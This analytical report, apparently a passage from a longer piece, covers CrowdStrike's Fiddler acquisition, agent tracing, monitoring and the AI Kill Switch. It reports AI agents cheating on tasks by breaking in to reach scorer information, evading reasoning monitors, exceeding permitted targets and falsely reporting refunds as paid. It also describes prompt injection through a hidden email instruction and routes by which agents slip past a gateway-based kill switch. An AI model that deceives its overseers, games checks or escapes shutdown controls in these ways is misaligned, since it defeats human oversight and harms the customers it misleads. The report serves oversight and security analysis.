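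The agents' circumstances supported what they wrote. Many were already very confident that their own task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use, but information about the scorer might have helped them pass anyway. An explanation that fits both an agent's words and its situation is stronger than one based on its reasoning alone.

METR still called its answers preliminary. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so its researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis had deliberately misled it. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

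The work took three researchers six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits. A disputed refund would be much simpler to investigate, but the retailer would probably have only the trace and perhaps a summary of the model's reasoning.

METR did not examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months. Fiddler's customers can't see how outside providers trained their models, so they can't tell from their traces how a behaviour arose in training.

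### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating these numbers into text. The method trains two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

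Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description could help rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader.

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that such translation tools were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models. Anthropic's interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Would this change your answer?* is another reason for caution, because in its tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tools for examining the model's internals gave no improvement.

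Fiddler can't fill this gap for most commercial models, because their providers don't give customers the activations. A company could use tools that read activations on an open-weight model that it runs itself, but would otherwise depend on the provider's monitoring.

### Whether the agent stayed within its task

Nobody can prove that an agent stayed within its task until someone has stated the task's limits. For example, a retailer could write that the agent may refund no more than the price of the order, once per order, to the original card, and within 30 days of delivery. Software can check each of these conditions against payment and delivery records, but instructions such as "handle refunds" or "be reasonable" are too vague to check this way.

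The agent that retrieved last year's policy paid a refund after 45 days. That was within its task if its instructions were to follow the policy it found, but not if they set a 30-day limit. The trace would show the same actions in both cases.

A clear limit makes a violation easier to prove but doesn't prevent it. The OpenAI agents' instructions allowed only one approach to each task, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on how it had configured its test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists explicit boundaries among the extra layers of defence the company had needed.

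OpenAI later built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its public products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI could measure this because it had defined the permitted targets beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the situations in the test.

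To prove that every task was free of violations, a company also needs a complete record. Suppose it checks a random sample of 3,000 traces and finds no violations. If its check never misses one, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of tasks contained a violation. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could still commit violations in almost 100 of them.

### What EU law requires

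Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it while it is in use. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

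These duties do not apply yet. For uses such as lending and hiring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that decided whether people could borrow money probably would. A complete Fiddler trace would supply much of what that agent's log must contain, including the times, inputs, outputs and tool calls. But the lender's settings could make the log inadequate. Seven days of storage would be far too short, and a 5% sample would probably leave out required events. The lender might also have to record events outside the trace, such as an employee overruling the agent.

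Article 12 does not require a record of the model's reasoning. Under Article 86, people affected by some high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A trace could help, for example by showing which income figure a lending agent used. A company could therefore meet these duties without fully keeping Kurtz's promise to explain why an agent acted.

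### Finding faults with an incomplete record

An incomplete record can still help developers find and fix faults. If an agent makes mistakes in 1% of 100,000 tasks, a 5% sample will contain about 50 of those mistakes. If 40 of the 50 follow a payment timeout, the developer can start by changing how the agent handles timeouts, then check whether the mistakes stop. If they do, the repair is useful even if the model's stated reason for the mistakes was false.

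Written reasoning can help in the same way. If a model writes that it will ignore a payment error, the developer has a strong lead, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI still monitors its models' reasoning, even though Astra was able to evade the monitors in some tests. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which it said takes significant computing power.

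This argument is strongest for common faults that the agent has no reason to hide, since a small sample can miss rare ones.

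## How Fiddler's monitoring would fit into Falcon

CrowdStrike plans to combine Falcon's records of what happens on a company's computers with Fiddler's records of the model calls, documents and tool results inside an agent's application. In announcements quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), CrowdStrike described the division of work: "Guardian secures agents from attack and misuse; Fiddler validates they behaved as intended." In practice, the two products overlap, because both already inspect prompts and record some of what agents do.

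### What Falcon records on a computer

According to CrowdStrike, the Falcon sensor captures file changes, network connections, and the commands and scripts that applications run. Security staff can trace suspicious activity back to the process, or running program, that started it. If a coding agent deletes a folder, the record shows which process deleted it and which process launched that one.

The sensor works without help from an agent's developer, so it also records programs the security team doesn't know about. CrowdStrike says its sensors have detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices, with nearly 160 million copies in total. These figures count applications, so they don't show how many agents customers run.

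But a record of processes contains little about the content of an agent's work. The sensor on the refund agent's server would record a connection to the payment service, though not normally which refund policy the agent had retrieved, or that the agent had told a customer about a payment that never happened.

### Falcon Guardian and prompt screening

Falcon Guardian grew out of Pangea's technology, CrowdStrike's product chief, Shipley, told SiliconANGLE in September. CrowdStrike released an earlier version, Falcon AI Detection and Response, on 15 December 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). It monitored employees' use of AI and blocked attacks in prompts, according to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*. In March 2026, CrowdStrike added tools for finding unapproved AI. Guardian added the ability to shut down agents that the security team hasn't approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike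 launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026).

If a customer tells the refund agent to ignore its rules and pay $5,000, prompt screening can block the message before the model receives it. But the screening, like Fiddler's own safety checks, would probably let the false refund message through.

CrowdStrike says Guardian combines information from the operating system, network traffic on the endpoint, and hooks in the agents themselves. A hook is a point in a program where other software can intervene, for example just before an agent uses a tool. If a coding agent writes and runs a clean-up script, a hook might capture only the request to run it, while the operating system's records would show each file the script deleted. The network traffic could show what the agent sent to its model.

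Guardian's coverage is clearest for agents on Windows and macOS computers, the two systems that NAND Research names. A retailer would more likely run its refund agent on a cloud server, often under Linux. CrowdStrike says Guardian also finds agents in cloud systems and in software that companies use over the internet. Mitchell (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian for AI agents* that the company has connected Falcon to Google's Agent Gateway, Gemini Enterprise and Agent Registry. What Guardian can record and control outside the endpoint probably depends on connections like these.

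Guardian's list of agents could also show which ones nobody has connected to Fiddler. If Guardian finds 140 agents and only 90 send traces to Fiddler, the customer has 50 to look into. A customer of both companies can already make that comparison by hand. Falcon Observe could automate it, though CrowdStrike hasn't specifically promised this.

### How Falcon would learn an agent's normal behaviour

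On 4 November CrowdStrike announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, its feature for spotting agents that depart from their normal behaviour. Alspach reported that it "will be available" in Falcon Next-Gen SIEM but gave no date. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects records from many sources so that analysts can search them together. CrowdStrike says Guardian already sends its agent data to Falcon Next-Gen SIEM.

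Suppose the refund agent normally makes 400 to 600 payments a day. If it made 1,500 in one day, the software could raise an alert even if each payment was within the agent's permissions. The cause might be a thief exploiting the agent or a faulty product that many customers had returned. Fiddler's traces would help an analyst tell which, because they contain the customer's request and the order records behind each payment.

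New agents are harder to judge because they have no past behaviour to compare with. Shipley told reporters that the software also learns the normal behaviour of the person behind each agent, which may help. If someone in marketing starts a new agent and it opens payroll files, the software could compare that with what the employee normally does. Replacing an existing agent's model could cause a burst of alerts about changes that the developers intended.

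The table shows what a Fiddler trace could add to each part of Falcon in a refund case.

| Part of Falcon | What it covers | What a Fiddler trace could add |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon sensor | Programs, commands, files and network connections | The policy the agent retrieved and the payment tool's reply |
| Prompt screening | Attacks and sensitive data in text | The tool calls that came before the reply |
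| Falcon Guardian | Which agents exist, what people asked them to do and what they did | A score for whether the reply matches the evidence |
| Agent Insider Threat Detection (announced) | Departures from normal behaviour | The steps behind an unusual task |

### Testing agents with Dreadnode

Dreadnode's software attacks an AI system before release to find weaknesses that a real attacker could use. According to Deutscher, it has more than 100 attack methods and also looks for flaws in MCP servers, the programs through which many agents reach their tools. It ranks the flaws it finds by severity so administrators can fix the most urgent first.

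One test of the refund agent might use a customer's email with a hidden instruction to send the money to a different card. If the agent obeyed, the finding should rank high because an attacker could steal money. If another test only got the agent to reveal its greeting template, the developers could fix that later.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack won't work. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even if every attempt fails, the result applies only to the attacks and the agent version tested.

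Fiddler's tests before release instead check whether an agent does its ordinary work properly. An attack test might never reveal that an agent falsely reports success after a payment service stops responding, because the outage isn't an attack. But a test of ordinary refunds might contain no hostile emails.

CrowdStrike plans to feed Dreadnode's findings into Guardian, which would use them to recommend security improvements. It also wants to use what Dreadnode learns to improve SafeMind, its own set of AI models for security work, and Dreadnode's team will join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab, Alspach reported. Both the Fiddler and Dreadnode deals should close by the end of January 2027.

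### What the AI Kill Switch does now

The AI Kill Switch is a Guardian feature that lets an authorised administrator cut off an agent. CrowdStrike described three powers when it announced the feature on 3 November: stopping the agent where it runs, blocking it from restarting, and cutting off its access to the company's network. Several news reports described all three as if customers could already use them.

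At launch, the kill switch appears to have controlled only the agent's access to models. CrowdStrike's post *CrowdStrike Introduces AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the live control works through a gateway, that CrowdStrike plans to add termination on endpoints "soon" but has given no date, and that controls for cloud systems, identities, online software and browsers are still in development.

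CrowdStrike's press release is harder to reconcile with this. It said that the Kill Switch "starts on the endpoint, where the Falcon sensor already operates", but used the future tense for the power to terminate an agent. Most likely, the endpoint is central to the planned design, while the feature works today at the gateway. Deutscher quoted Michael Devins, a director of product marketing at CrowdStrike, calling the launch "the first step toward broader enforcement".

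| Control | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Blocking access to models through a connected gateway | Available |
| Recording who used the switch | Part of the announced design |
| Ending the agent's program on an endpoint | Announced, no date |
| Blocking a restart on the endpoint | Announced, no separate date |
| Cutting the agent's access to the company's network | Announced, no separate date |

Blocking model access stops most agents from choosing another step, because an agent's program has to run its model again after each tool result. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reported that the block doesn't delete the agent's code. The program can keep running, as can any work that no longer needs the model. For example, if a coding agent has already started a script that copies files, the script may finish after the agent loses access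 to the model.

The block may also stop a restarted agent from doing useful work, provided the gateway still recognises it. If someone restarts the agent with a new name and key, the gateway might treat it as a different agent. Blocking the program itself on the endpoint would be a stronger control.

Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told CNBC that the switch was "very binary", while Shipley said administrators could use it "with surgical precision". Both descriptions can be true if an administrator can choose a single agent but can only let it run or stop it. Shipley said administrators could also shut down all AI at once.

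A person has to decide whether to stop an agent and whether to let it run again. This reduces the risk that a false alarm will shut down a useful agent, but it also gives a faulty agent more time to act. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments that Slashdot quoted. Kaushik said that it might not reverse payments already begun or messages already sent, and that its value depends on how quickly someone detects the problem.

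SiliconANGLE reported in September that Shipley had said CrowdStrike had no kill switch, at least in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. CrowdStrike's own gateway was still in pre-beta testing on 1 September, but by 3 November it was generally available and came with Guardian at no extra charge.

### Agents that bypass the gateway

CrowdStrike does not appear to have said what happens to agents that bypass a supported gateway. The current switch probably wouldn't stop them, because a gateway can refuse only the requests that pass through it. Several kinds of agent are therefore beyond its reach.

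| How the agent reaches its model | Likely effect of a block at the gateway | What else the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Through a connected gateway | The agent can't get its next step | Cancel its access to tools as well |
| Directly, with the company's key | None | Cancel the key with the model's provider |
| Directly, with an employee's own account | None | Block the provider's address or isolate the computer |
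| Through a model on the same computer | None | Stop the program or isolate the computer |
| Inside another company's online service | None, unless that service uses the gateway | Turn the agent off there and cancel its access to company data |

Some of these alternatives already exist in Falcon. Security staff can isolate an endpoint, which cuts off an agent running on it whichever model it uses, but also cuts off everything else on that machine. That may be acceptable for one employee's laptop, but isolating a server that runs both the refund agent and the shop's checkout could cost more than the agent's mistakes.

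A company can make the gateway harder to bypass by storing the model provider's key there and giving agents only a key to the gateway. An agent that tries to contact the provider directly then has no valid key. This works for agents the company builds, but not for an employee who pays for a separate account. To stop that, the company would also have to block direct connections to model providers on its network. The Zscaler purchase may eventually help, since CrowdStrike (2026) says it will bring network security to Falcon.

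Customers also need to know whether the Kill Switch works with their gateway. EconoTimes reports that it can use a third-party gateway connected to the agent, and CrowdStrike has advertised a growing group of gateway partners. But a partner may have connected its gateway only to let Falcon inspect prompts. A customer that uses Fiddler with a gateway such as LiteLLM or Portkey should check that the Kill Switch can block an agent through that gateway before relying on it.

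### From a false refund message to a shutdown

Suppose the payment service that failed in the refund example stays down, and the agent keeps telling some customers that their money is on its way. The retailer uses both Falcon and Fiddler's current product, and the agent calls its model through Falcon's gateway.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A Fiddler judge finds replies that contradict the payment errors, and Fiddler sends an alert | Available from Fiddler, announced for Falcon Observe |
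| Handover | The alert appears in Falcon beside the agent's other records | Assumed |
| Investigation of the trace | An analyst opens several traces and finds the same payment error before each false message | Available from Fiddler, announced for Falcon Observe |
| Investigation of the server | The analyst checks whether someone has altered the agent or whether its program has contacted unfamiliar addresses | Available if the server runs the Falcon sensor |
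| Decision | An authorised administrator decides to stop the agent | Available |
| Loss of model access | The gateway refuses the agent's model calls | Available in this example because the agent uses the gateway |
| End of the program | Falcon stops the agent's program and blocks a restart | Announced |
| Loss of network access | Falcon cuts the agent off from the company's systems | Announced |
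| Repair | Employees contact the customers and make the missing payments | Assumed, and done by the retailer |

The agent can keep misleading customers until someone shuts it down. If it handles four refunds a minute during the outage and falsely reports success in 45% of them, the rate in the earlier invented experiment, it would send 1.8 false messages a minute. If the alert takes five minutes, the investigation ten and the decision another five, the agent would mislead about 36 customers in that time.

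Checking the server also matters because an attacker might have caused the false message by changing the agent's instructions to hide stolen payments. The trace would show the altered instructions if the agent sent them to its model, and Falcon's records might show who changed the file. If the analyst finds no tampering, the cause is probably the way the model responds to the payment error, which the developers would need to fix.

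It is also unclear in this example who should receive the alert. Falcon's main users are security analysts, who may know little about the retailer's refund process. The customer service team would recognise the problem more easily but might not have permission to use the Kill Switch. The retailer would have to decide in advance who investigates such alerts and who can stop the agent.

Stopping the whole agent may not be the best choice. If it also answers questions about deliveries, a developer could turn off only its payment tool and have it send refund requests to employees. The developer would also need to change the agent's instructions to stop the false refund messages, because the agent could still send them without the payment tool.

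### Matching a trace to activity on a computer

To combine the two records, Falcon Observe would need to tell when a step in a trace and an event on a computer belong to the same task. CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have explained how it will do this. OpenTelemetry, the standard that Fiddler's traces follow, has fields for a computer's name and a process ID, and the sensor can supply the same details. If both records include them, Falcon can link a trace to the program that produced it.

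For some agents, the exact step is easy to find. If a coding agent's trace shows a request to run a test command at 10:02:15, and the sensor records the same command starting on the same computer a moment later, the two records almost certainly refer to the same event. The sensor would also show the agent's process as the parent of the command's process.

The refund agent's records are harder to match, because one program may serve many customers at once. If it makes ten payment calls a second and the two records' clocks could differ by up to half a second, one payment step in a trace could match about ten events in the other record. Programs also often send many requests over one network connection, so the sensor might record a single connection for a hundred refunds.

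A developer can solve part of this problem by attaching the trace's ID to each payment request. If the payment service stores the ID, an investigator can match the trace directly to the ledger. This is more useful than a match with the sensor's records for finding out whether the customer was paid.

CrowdStrike has described a service called Agentic IdP that gives every agent its own identity and grants it access only for the length of a task, according to SiliconANGLE. If both the trace and the access records contained that identity, an investigator could tell apart two agents running on the same server. Shipley claimed that this approach, with Guardian, would have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but said the system isn't foolproof.

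Once the records are matched, comparing them can expose discrepancies that neither would show alone. If the sensor records the agent's program uploading a file but the trace contains no such step, the developer may have forgotten to record that tool, or an attacker may have taken over the program.

### Where the products overlap

CrowdStrike would own two sets of tools for screening prompts, Fiddler's Centor models and those that came with Pangea. Running both on every message would add delay and could block more harmless text. If each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts and their mistakes were independent, together they would block almost 2%. CrowdStrike could instead use Pangea's tools to detect attacks and Fiddler's to check whether sources support a reply, which is closer to Fiddler's speciality.

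The products also overlap for coding agents. Guardian uses hooks to monitor and control agents on endpoints. CrowdStrike also announced a connection with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent, at the same time as the Fiddler deal. Fiddler has its own control plane for coding agents, which includes technology from Lumeus. Two systems could therefore check the same tool call on a developer's computer, perhaps under different rules. If one allows the call and the other blocks it, someone has to work out which rule applied.

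CrowdStrike also has more than one product that imitates attackers. Its new Agentic Adversary Emulation, still in early access in November, looks for ways to combine weaknesses across an organisation to reach its most important systems, then repeats the attack to check whether a fix worked. Dreadnode focuses on the AI system itself. Dreadnode could find a way to manipulate the refund agent, and Agentic Adversary Emulation could then test how far an attacker could get from there.

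If Falcon and Fiddler each store a customer's message, the retailer has to protect both copies and delete both when the law requires it. A combined product could keep one copy, but the first version of Falcon Observe may not if it stays close to Fiddler's existing software.

### Agents on machines without Falcon

Fiddler's current software doesn't need the Falcon sensor, because the agent's own program sends the traces. Falcon Observe could therefore technically cover an agent on a machine without Falcon. In an announcement quoted by Slashdot, CrowdStrike said the product will track "first-party, third-party, and coding agents". CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have said whether customers can buy it without the rest of Falcon.

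On such a machine, Falcon Observe could still score the refund agent's replies and show the failed payment. An investigator would have no sensor record to check the trace against, and Falcon could not end the program, even after CrowdStrike releases that feature. The Kill Switch could still cut the agent off from its model if the agent's requests passed through a supported gateway.

Agents that run inside a supplier's service are harder to monitor. The retailer can't install a sensor on the supplier's servers or add tracing code to the agent, so it depends on the records the supplier chooses to share. If the supplier sends only the customer's request and the final reply, Falcon Observe would have a record of the promised refund but no record of the payment error to compare it with.

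## Why CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler

CrowdStrike says that businesses will hold back on AI agents unless they can oversee them, and that Fiddler will supply part of that oversight. Judging by its accounts, it also seems to have a commercial reason: a growing share of its business comes from customers whose licence makes it easy to add modules, and Fiddler gives it another module to offer them. Figures support this commercial reason, but the evidence that a lack of oversight holds businesses back comes mostly from CrowdStrike itself.

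### The reasons the companies give

Kurtz's argument about adoption mainly concerned the AI Kill Switch. In a post on X that Otto quoted, he wrote that companies can run more agents if they are sure they can shut down any one of them. When talking about Fiddler, he stressed explanation, because a company may have to tell a regulator or its own board what an agent did. The two arguments support each other, because a retailer that can trace its refund agent's mistakes and stop the agent quickly has less to lose by letting it handle larger refunds.

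Kurtz also described a change in what CrowdStrike sells, writing that security used to mean keeping attackers out, but "Safety is the bigger opportunity". CrowdStrike had been moving toward this message for months. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) quoted Kurtz calling the company "AI security infrastructure, critical to successful AI adoption". The Fiddler deal fits that strategy, though any company that sells safety tools has a reason to say customers need them.

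Gade said that companies need to understand what their agents do, intervene when they go off course and explain why, according to Deutscher. Fiddler had been planning since January to offer all of this itself. CrowdStrike would give it a sensor that can act on customers' computers and a much larger sales force, but Fiddler doesn't appear to have said whether it agreed to sell for those reasons.

### Whether poor oversight holds companies back

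Kurtz gave no figures for the effect of oversight on adoption in the remarks that Otto and Alspach quoted. A June 2025 forecast from Gartner offers some support for his argument. Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Fiddler's software could help with risk controls, and perhaps show whether an agent does useful work, but it would add to the costs. The forecast also doesn't break down the cancellations by reason.

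CrowdStrike has counted at least 1,800 AI applications, and it sells tools for finding unapproved AI. This suggests that employees at many companies started using some of these applications before their security teams had any control over them.

Oversight may have more effect on how much companies let their agents do than on how many agents they use. A retailer might start by letting its refund agent pay up to $50 at a time and send larger requests to employees. If a few months of traces showed few mistakes, the retailer could raise the limit to $500, and the same agent would handle more of the work.

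The argument is strongest where the law requires records. From December 2027, a lender in the European Union will need adequate logs to use a high-risk credit agent lawfully. Even then, the lender could keep those logs without buying Fiddler's software.

Sales of oversight tools can't show whether the tools lead companies to run more agents, because companies that already plan to run many agents are also the most likely to buy the tools. If one company goes from 200 agents to 500 after buying a tool, and a similar company without it goes from 200 to 480, the tool probably made little difference. CrowdStrike could make this comparison among its own customers, since Falcon Guardian counts their agents.

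### Another module to sell

With Falcon Flex, a customer commits to spending a certain amount and chooses which Falcon modules to spend it on. CrowdStrike says customers "commit once and expand from there". For example, a retailer might commit $1 million and use $850,000 of it. If Falcon Observe cost $100,000, the retailer could add it without negotiating a new contract. CrowdStrike would get no extra money at first, because the $100,000 would come out of the original commitment, but the retailer would have only $50,000 left and might commit more next time.

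Flex has grown quickly. In October 2025, accounts that had adopted it made up more than $1.35 billion of CrowdStrike's ARR, or 27% of the total (CrowdStrike, 2025). Ehsan later put the figure at more than $2.29 billion, up 101% in a year. Ehsan was writing before the November results, so this figure probably describes the end of July 2026, when CrowdStrike's total ARR was about $5.84 billion. If so, the share rose to about 39% in nine months.

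These figures overstate how much new business Flex has created, because they include all the ARR of any account that adopts it. If a customer moves a $2 million contract to Flex and buys nothing more, the Flex figure rises by $2 million and CrowdStrike's total doesn't change. But CrowdStrike also added $419.2 million to its total ARR in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 58% more than it added a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the increase to customers who moved more of their security to Falcon through Flex.

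Falcon Guardian is the best evidence that these customers will pay for AI security. When CrowdStrike reported results on 23 November, Kurtz said Guardian had passed $100 million in ARR "in its first year following the quarter end", according to 24/7 Wall St. The product had been called Guardian for less than three months, so the figure presumably includes the earlier version, released in December 2025. The figure also depends on how CrowdStrike divides a Flex customer's spending among modules, which Kurtz didn't explain in his statement.

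Even if the $100 million figure is right, Guardian brings in only about 1.6% of CrowdStrike's ARR. But $100 million is a lot for a new product, and the same sales from Falcon Observe would be enough to justify the acquisition's price. If 1,000 customers each paid $100,000 a year, and half of that remained after the cost of running and selling the product, CrowdStrike would recover $400 million in eight years, or sooner if sales grew. CrowdStrike hasn't announced a price for Falcon Observe, so these numbers only show the scale of sales it might need.

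### Why CrowdStrike didn't build its own

CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have explained why it bought this technology instead of developing it. The most likely reason is speed. Ehsan argued that the price matters less than having a complete platform before rivals do. CrowdStrike expects to start selling Falcon Observe within three months of announcing the deal, while Fiddler took almost two years to get from its first monitoring for live language-model applications to its full product for agents.

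CrowdStrike had also recently seen this approach work. It agreed to buy Pangea in September 2025, released a product for monitoring AI use that December, and developed that product into Guardian. If Kurtz's sales figure is right, Pangea's technology led to $100 million of ARR in about 14 months, though CrowdStrike's own engineers and sales staff also contributed.

CrowdStrike can build AI products itself. It took its gateway from pre-beta testing to general release in about two months. But a gateway allows or blocks requests, which is close to what security companies already do. Judging whether an agent's reply agrees with its sources requires different expertise.

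Some of Fiddler's product would be easy to copy. OpenTelemetry is an open standard, so any competent software company could collect and display traces. The evaluators and Centor models would take longer to copy, because developers need many examples of good and bad answers to train and test them. Fiddler's connections to agent toolkits also need constant maintenance as those toolkits change.

CrowdStrike would also gain engineers who know this field and customers outside its usual market of security teams. Fiddler has spent years selling to the data scientists and developers who build models.

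$400 million would pay for 400 engineers for two years at $500,000 each per year. CrowdStrike could almost certainly have built a basic version of Fiddler's product for less, but buying Fiddler gives it an earlier start and reduces the risk that its own version would fail.

### How high the price is

The reported $400 million price is about four times the capital that Fiddler said it had raised. This suggests that investors as a group made a profit, but it doesn't show whether CrowdStrike paid too much, because a startup can be worth far more or far less than the capital it raised.

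Revenue would be a better guide, but neither company has disclosed Fiddler's. The price is also uncertain. Ehsan noted that The Tech Buzz, citing unnamed sources, put it at roughly $300 million, with about $200 million for Dreadnode. The table shows how many years of ARR each price would represent at different sales levels.

| If Fiddler's ARR were | At a price of $400 million | At a price of $300 million |
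|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 times ARR | 30 times ARR |
| $20 million | 20 times ARR | 15 times ARR |
| $40 million | 10 times ARR | 7.5 times ARR |

Fiddler's claim that its revenue had more than quadrupled in 18 months doesn't narrow this range. Growth from $2 million to $8 million would fit the claim, as would growth from $10 million to $40 million. The higher price would be 50 times annual revenue in the first case and 10 times in the second.

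Investors valued CrowdStrike at about $235 billion in late November, or roughly 38 times its ARR. At the same multiple, $11 million of ARR from Falcon Observe would add more than $400 million to CrowdStrike's market value. This helps explain why a small purchase can look cheap to a company with a high share price. If the share price falls, the added value would shrink, but CrowdStrike couldn't get back the cash it plans to use for most of the payment.

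### Comparable deals

The Wall Street Journal reported a price of $260 million for Pangea, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025). Fiddler's reported price is about 54% higher. CrowdStrike didn't disclose terms when it announced either deal.

Pangea is the closest comparison because CrowdStrike bought both companies to extend Falcon to AI, and both screen prompts and responses. But Fiddler also evaluates agents' work, records their traces and monitors predictive models. The Fiddler deal also came more than a year later, when many more companies were using agents. These differences could explain Fiddler's higher price, but it is impossible to tell without revenue figures for both companies.

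Rivals had been making similar purchases.

| Buyer | Company | Announced | Price | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | More than $500 million (reported) | Scanning and testing AI models |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million | Guardrails and attack testing |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | $260 million (reported) | Guardrails |
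| Palo Alto Networks | Chronosphere | November 2025 | $3.35 billion | Monitoring cloud software |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | $95 million (reported) | Attack testing |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | November 2026 | $400 million (reported) | Monitoring AI models and agents |

Fiddler's price falls within the range for AI security startups. Protect AI and CalypsoAI are only rough comparisons because both focused on weaknesses and attacks, while much of Fiddler's software checks for ordinary mistakes.

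Chronosphere is too different to show whether Fiddler's price was fair, even though both companies sell "observability". Chronosphere helps engineers find faults in large cloud systems, such as a slow database. In the refund example, it might show that the payment service was down, but it wouldn't normally check whether what the agent told the customer was true. Chronosphere was also larger and better documented. Palo Alto Networks said it had more than $160 million of ARR, so its price was at most 21 times ARR. At the same multiple, Fiddler would need about $19 million of ARR to be worth $400 million.

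Palo Alto Networks' Chronosphere deal helps explain CrowdStrike's motives. It showed that one of CrowdStrike's main rivals also wanted to sell observability and security together, and was willing to spend billions of dollars to do so. CrowdStrike had reason to worry that customers who wanted both from one supplier would choose Palo Alto Networks.

### A neutral product with one owner

In January, Fiddler promised customers a "neutral control plane" for their agents. In November, Kurtz said the company resulting from the Zscaler deal would build "a single control plane to deploy AI, control AI" and run agents safely. A company can still use one control plane for many vendors' agents, but its owner would have its own products to promote.

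Fiddler would keep some of its neutrality under CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike doesn't sell general-purpose language models like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or rent out cloud servers like Amazon, so it has less reason than those companies to favour one model or cloud. It would also lose sales if Falcon Observe worked with only a few toolkits, because large companies often use several.

CrowdStrike's neutrality towards other security companies is more doubtful. A Fiddler customer might protect its computers with software from SentinelOne, a CrowdStrike rival. After the sale, that customer's traces, which may contain prompts, customer data and details of its internal systems, could go to CrowdStrike, which wants to replace SentinelOne. CrowdStrike could also make Falcon Observe work best with its own sensor and gateway, even if it continued to support others.

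CrowdStrike also has a conflict of interest when the record concerns its own products. If Falcon Guardian misses a prompt injection, the trace in Falcon Observe may be the best evidence of the failure, so the customer would depend on CrowdStrike for both the protection and the evidence that it didn't work. The customer could reduce this risk by sending a copy of its traces to a system that CrowdStrike doesn't control, which is possible because Fiddler uses OpenTelemetry. This open standard also makes it easier to leave CrowdStrike, although the customer would probably have to rebuild its evaluators, rules and alerts.

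There is little evidence so far of how partners and customers will react. The AMD collaboration that EconoTimes reported came 13 days after the CrowdStrike deal, so at least one partner was still willing to collaborate. But AMD mainly sells chips, so it has less reason than a security company to worry about CrowdStrike's ownership.

### Outside tests and existing customers

Ehsan wrote that every claim about capabilities made at the Barcelona conference came from CrowdStrike and that no outside party had tested them. Even so, buyers normally examine a company's software, contracts and accounts before signing, and CrowdStrike may have tested Centor on its own data. But its customers can't see any results from those checks, and the purchase could benefit CrowdStrike even if the product isn't good for them.

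CrowdStrike has warned that its unreleased features "are still in development and subject to change". Customers can test Falcon Observe on their own agents before paying for it, rather than rely on CrowdStrike's claims. Flex customers could do this fairly easily, but they could also add a module without much testing because it is convenient and their money is already committed.

CrowdStrike and Fiddler don't appear to have published plans for Fiddler's existing customers or answered the concern about neutrality. Existing contracts normally remain in force after a sale, but customers will want to know about renewal prices and whether they can keep the software without the rest of Falcon. Some will also need to run it on their own servers or on networks with no internet connection.

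Customers who use Fiddler to monitor predictive models, such as lenders, also have reason to ask whether CrowdStrike will keep developing this older part of the product. Kurtz's public case for the deal was about agents, and CrowdStrike's summary of Falcon Observe doesn't mention credit-risk scores or the object-recognition models that the US Navy uses. CrowdStrike could keep supporting predictive-model monitoring at little cost without developing it further. The concern applies to Nielsen too, because it uses Fiddler for both predictive models and agents.

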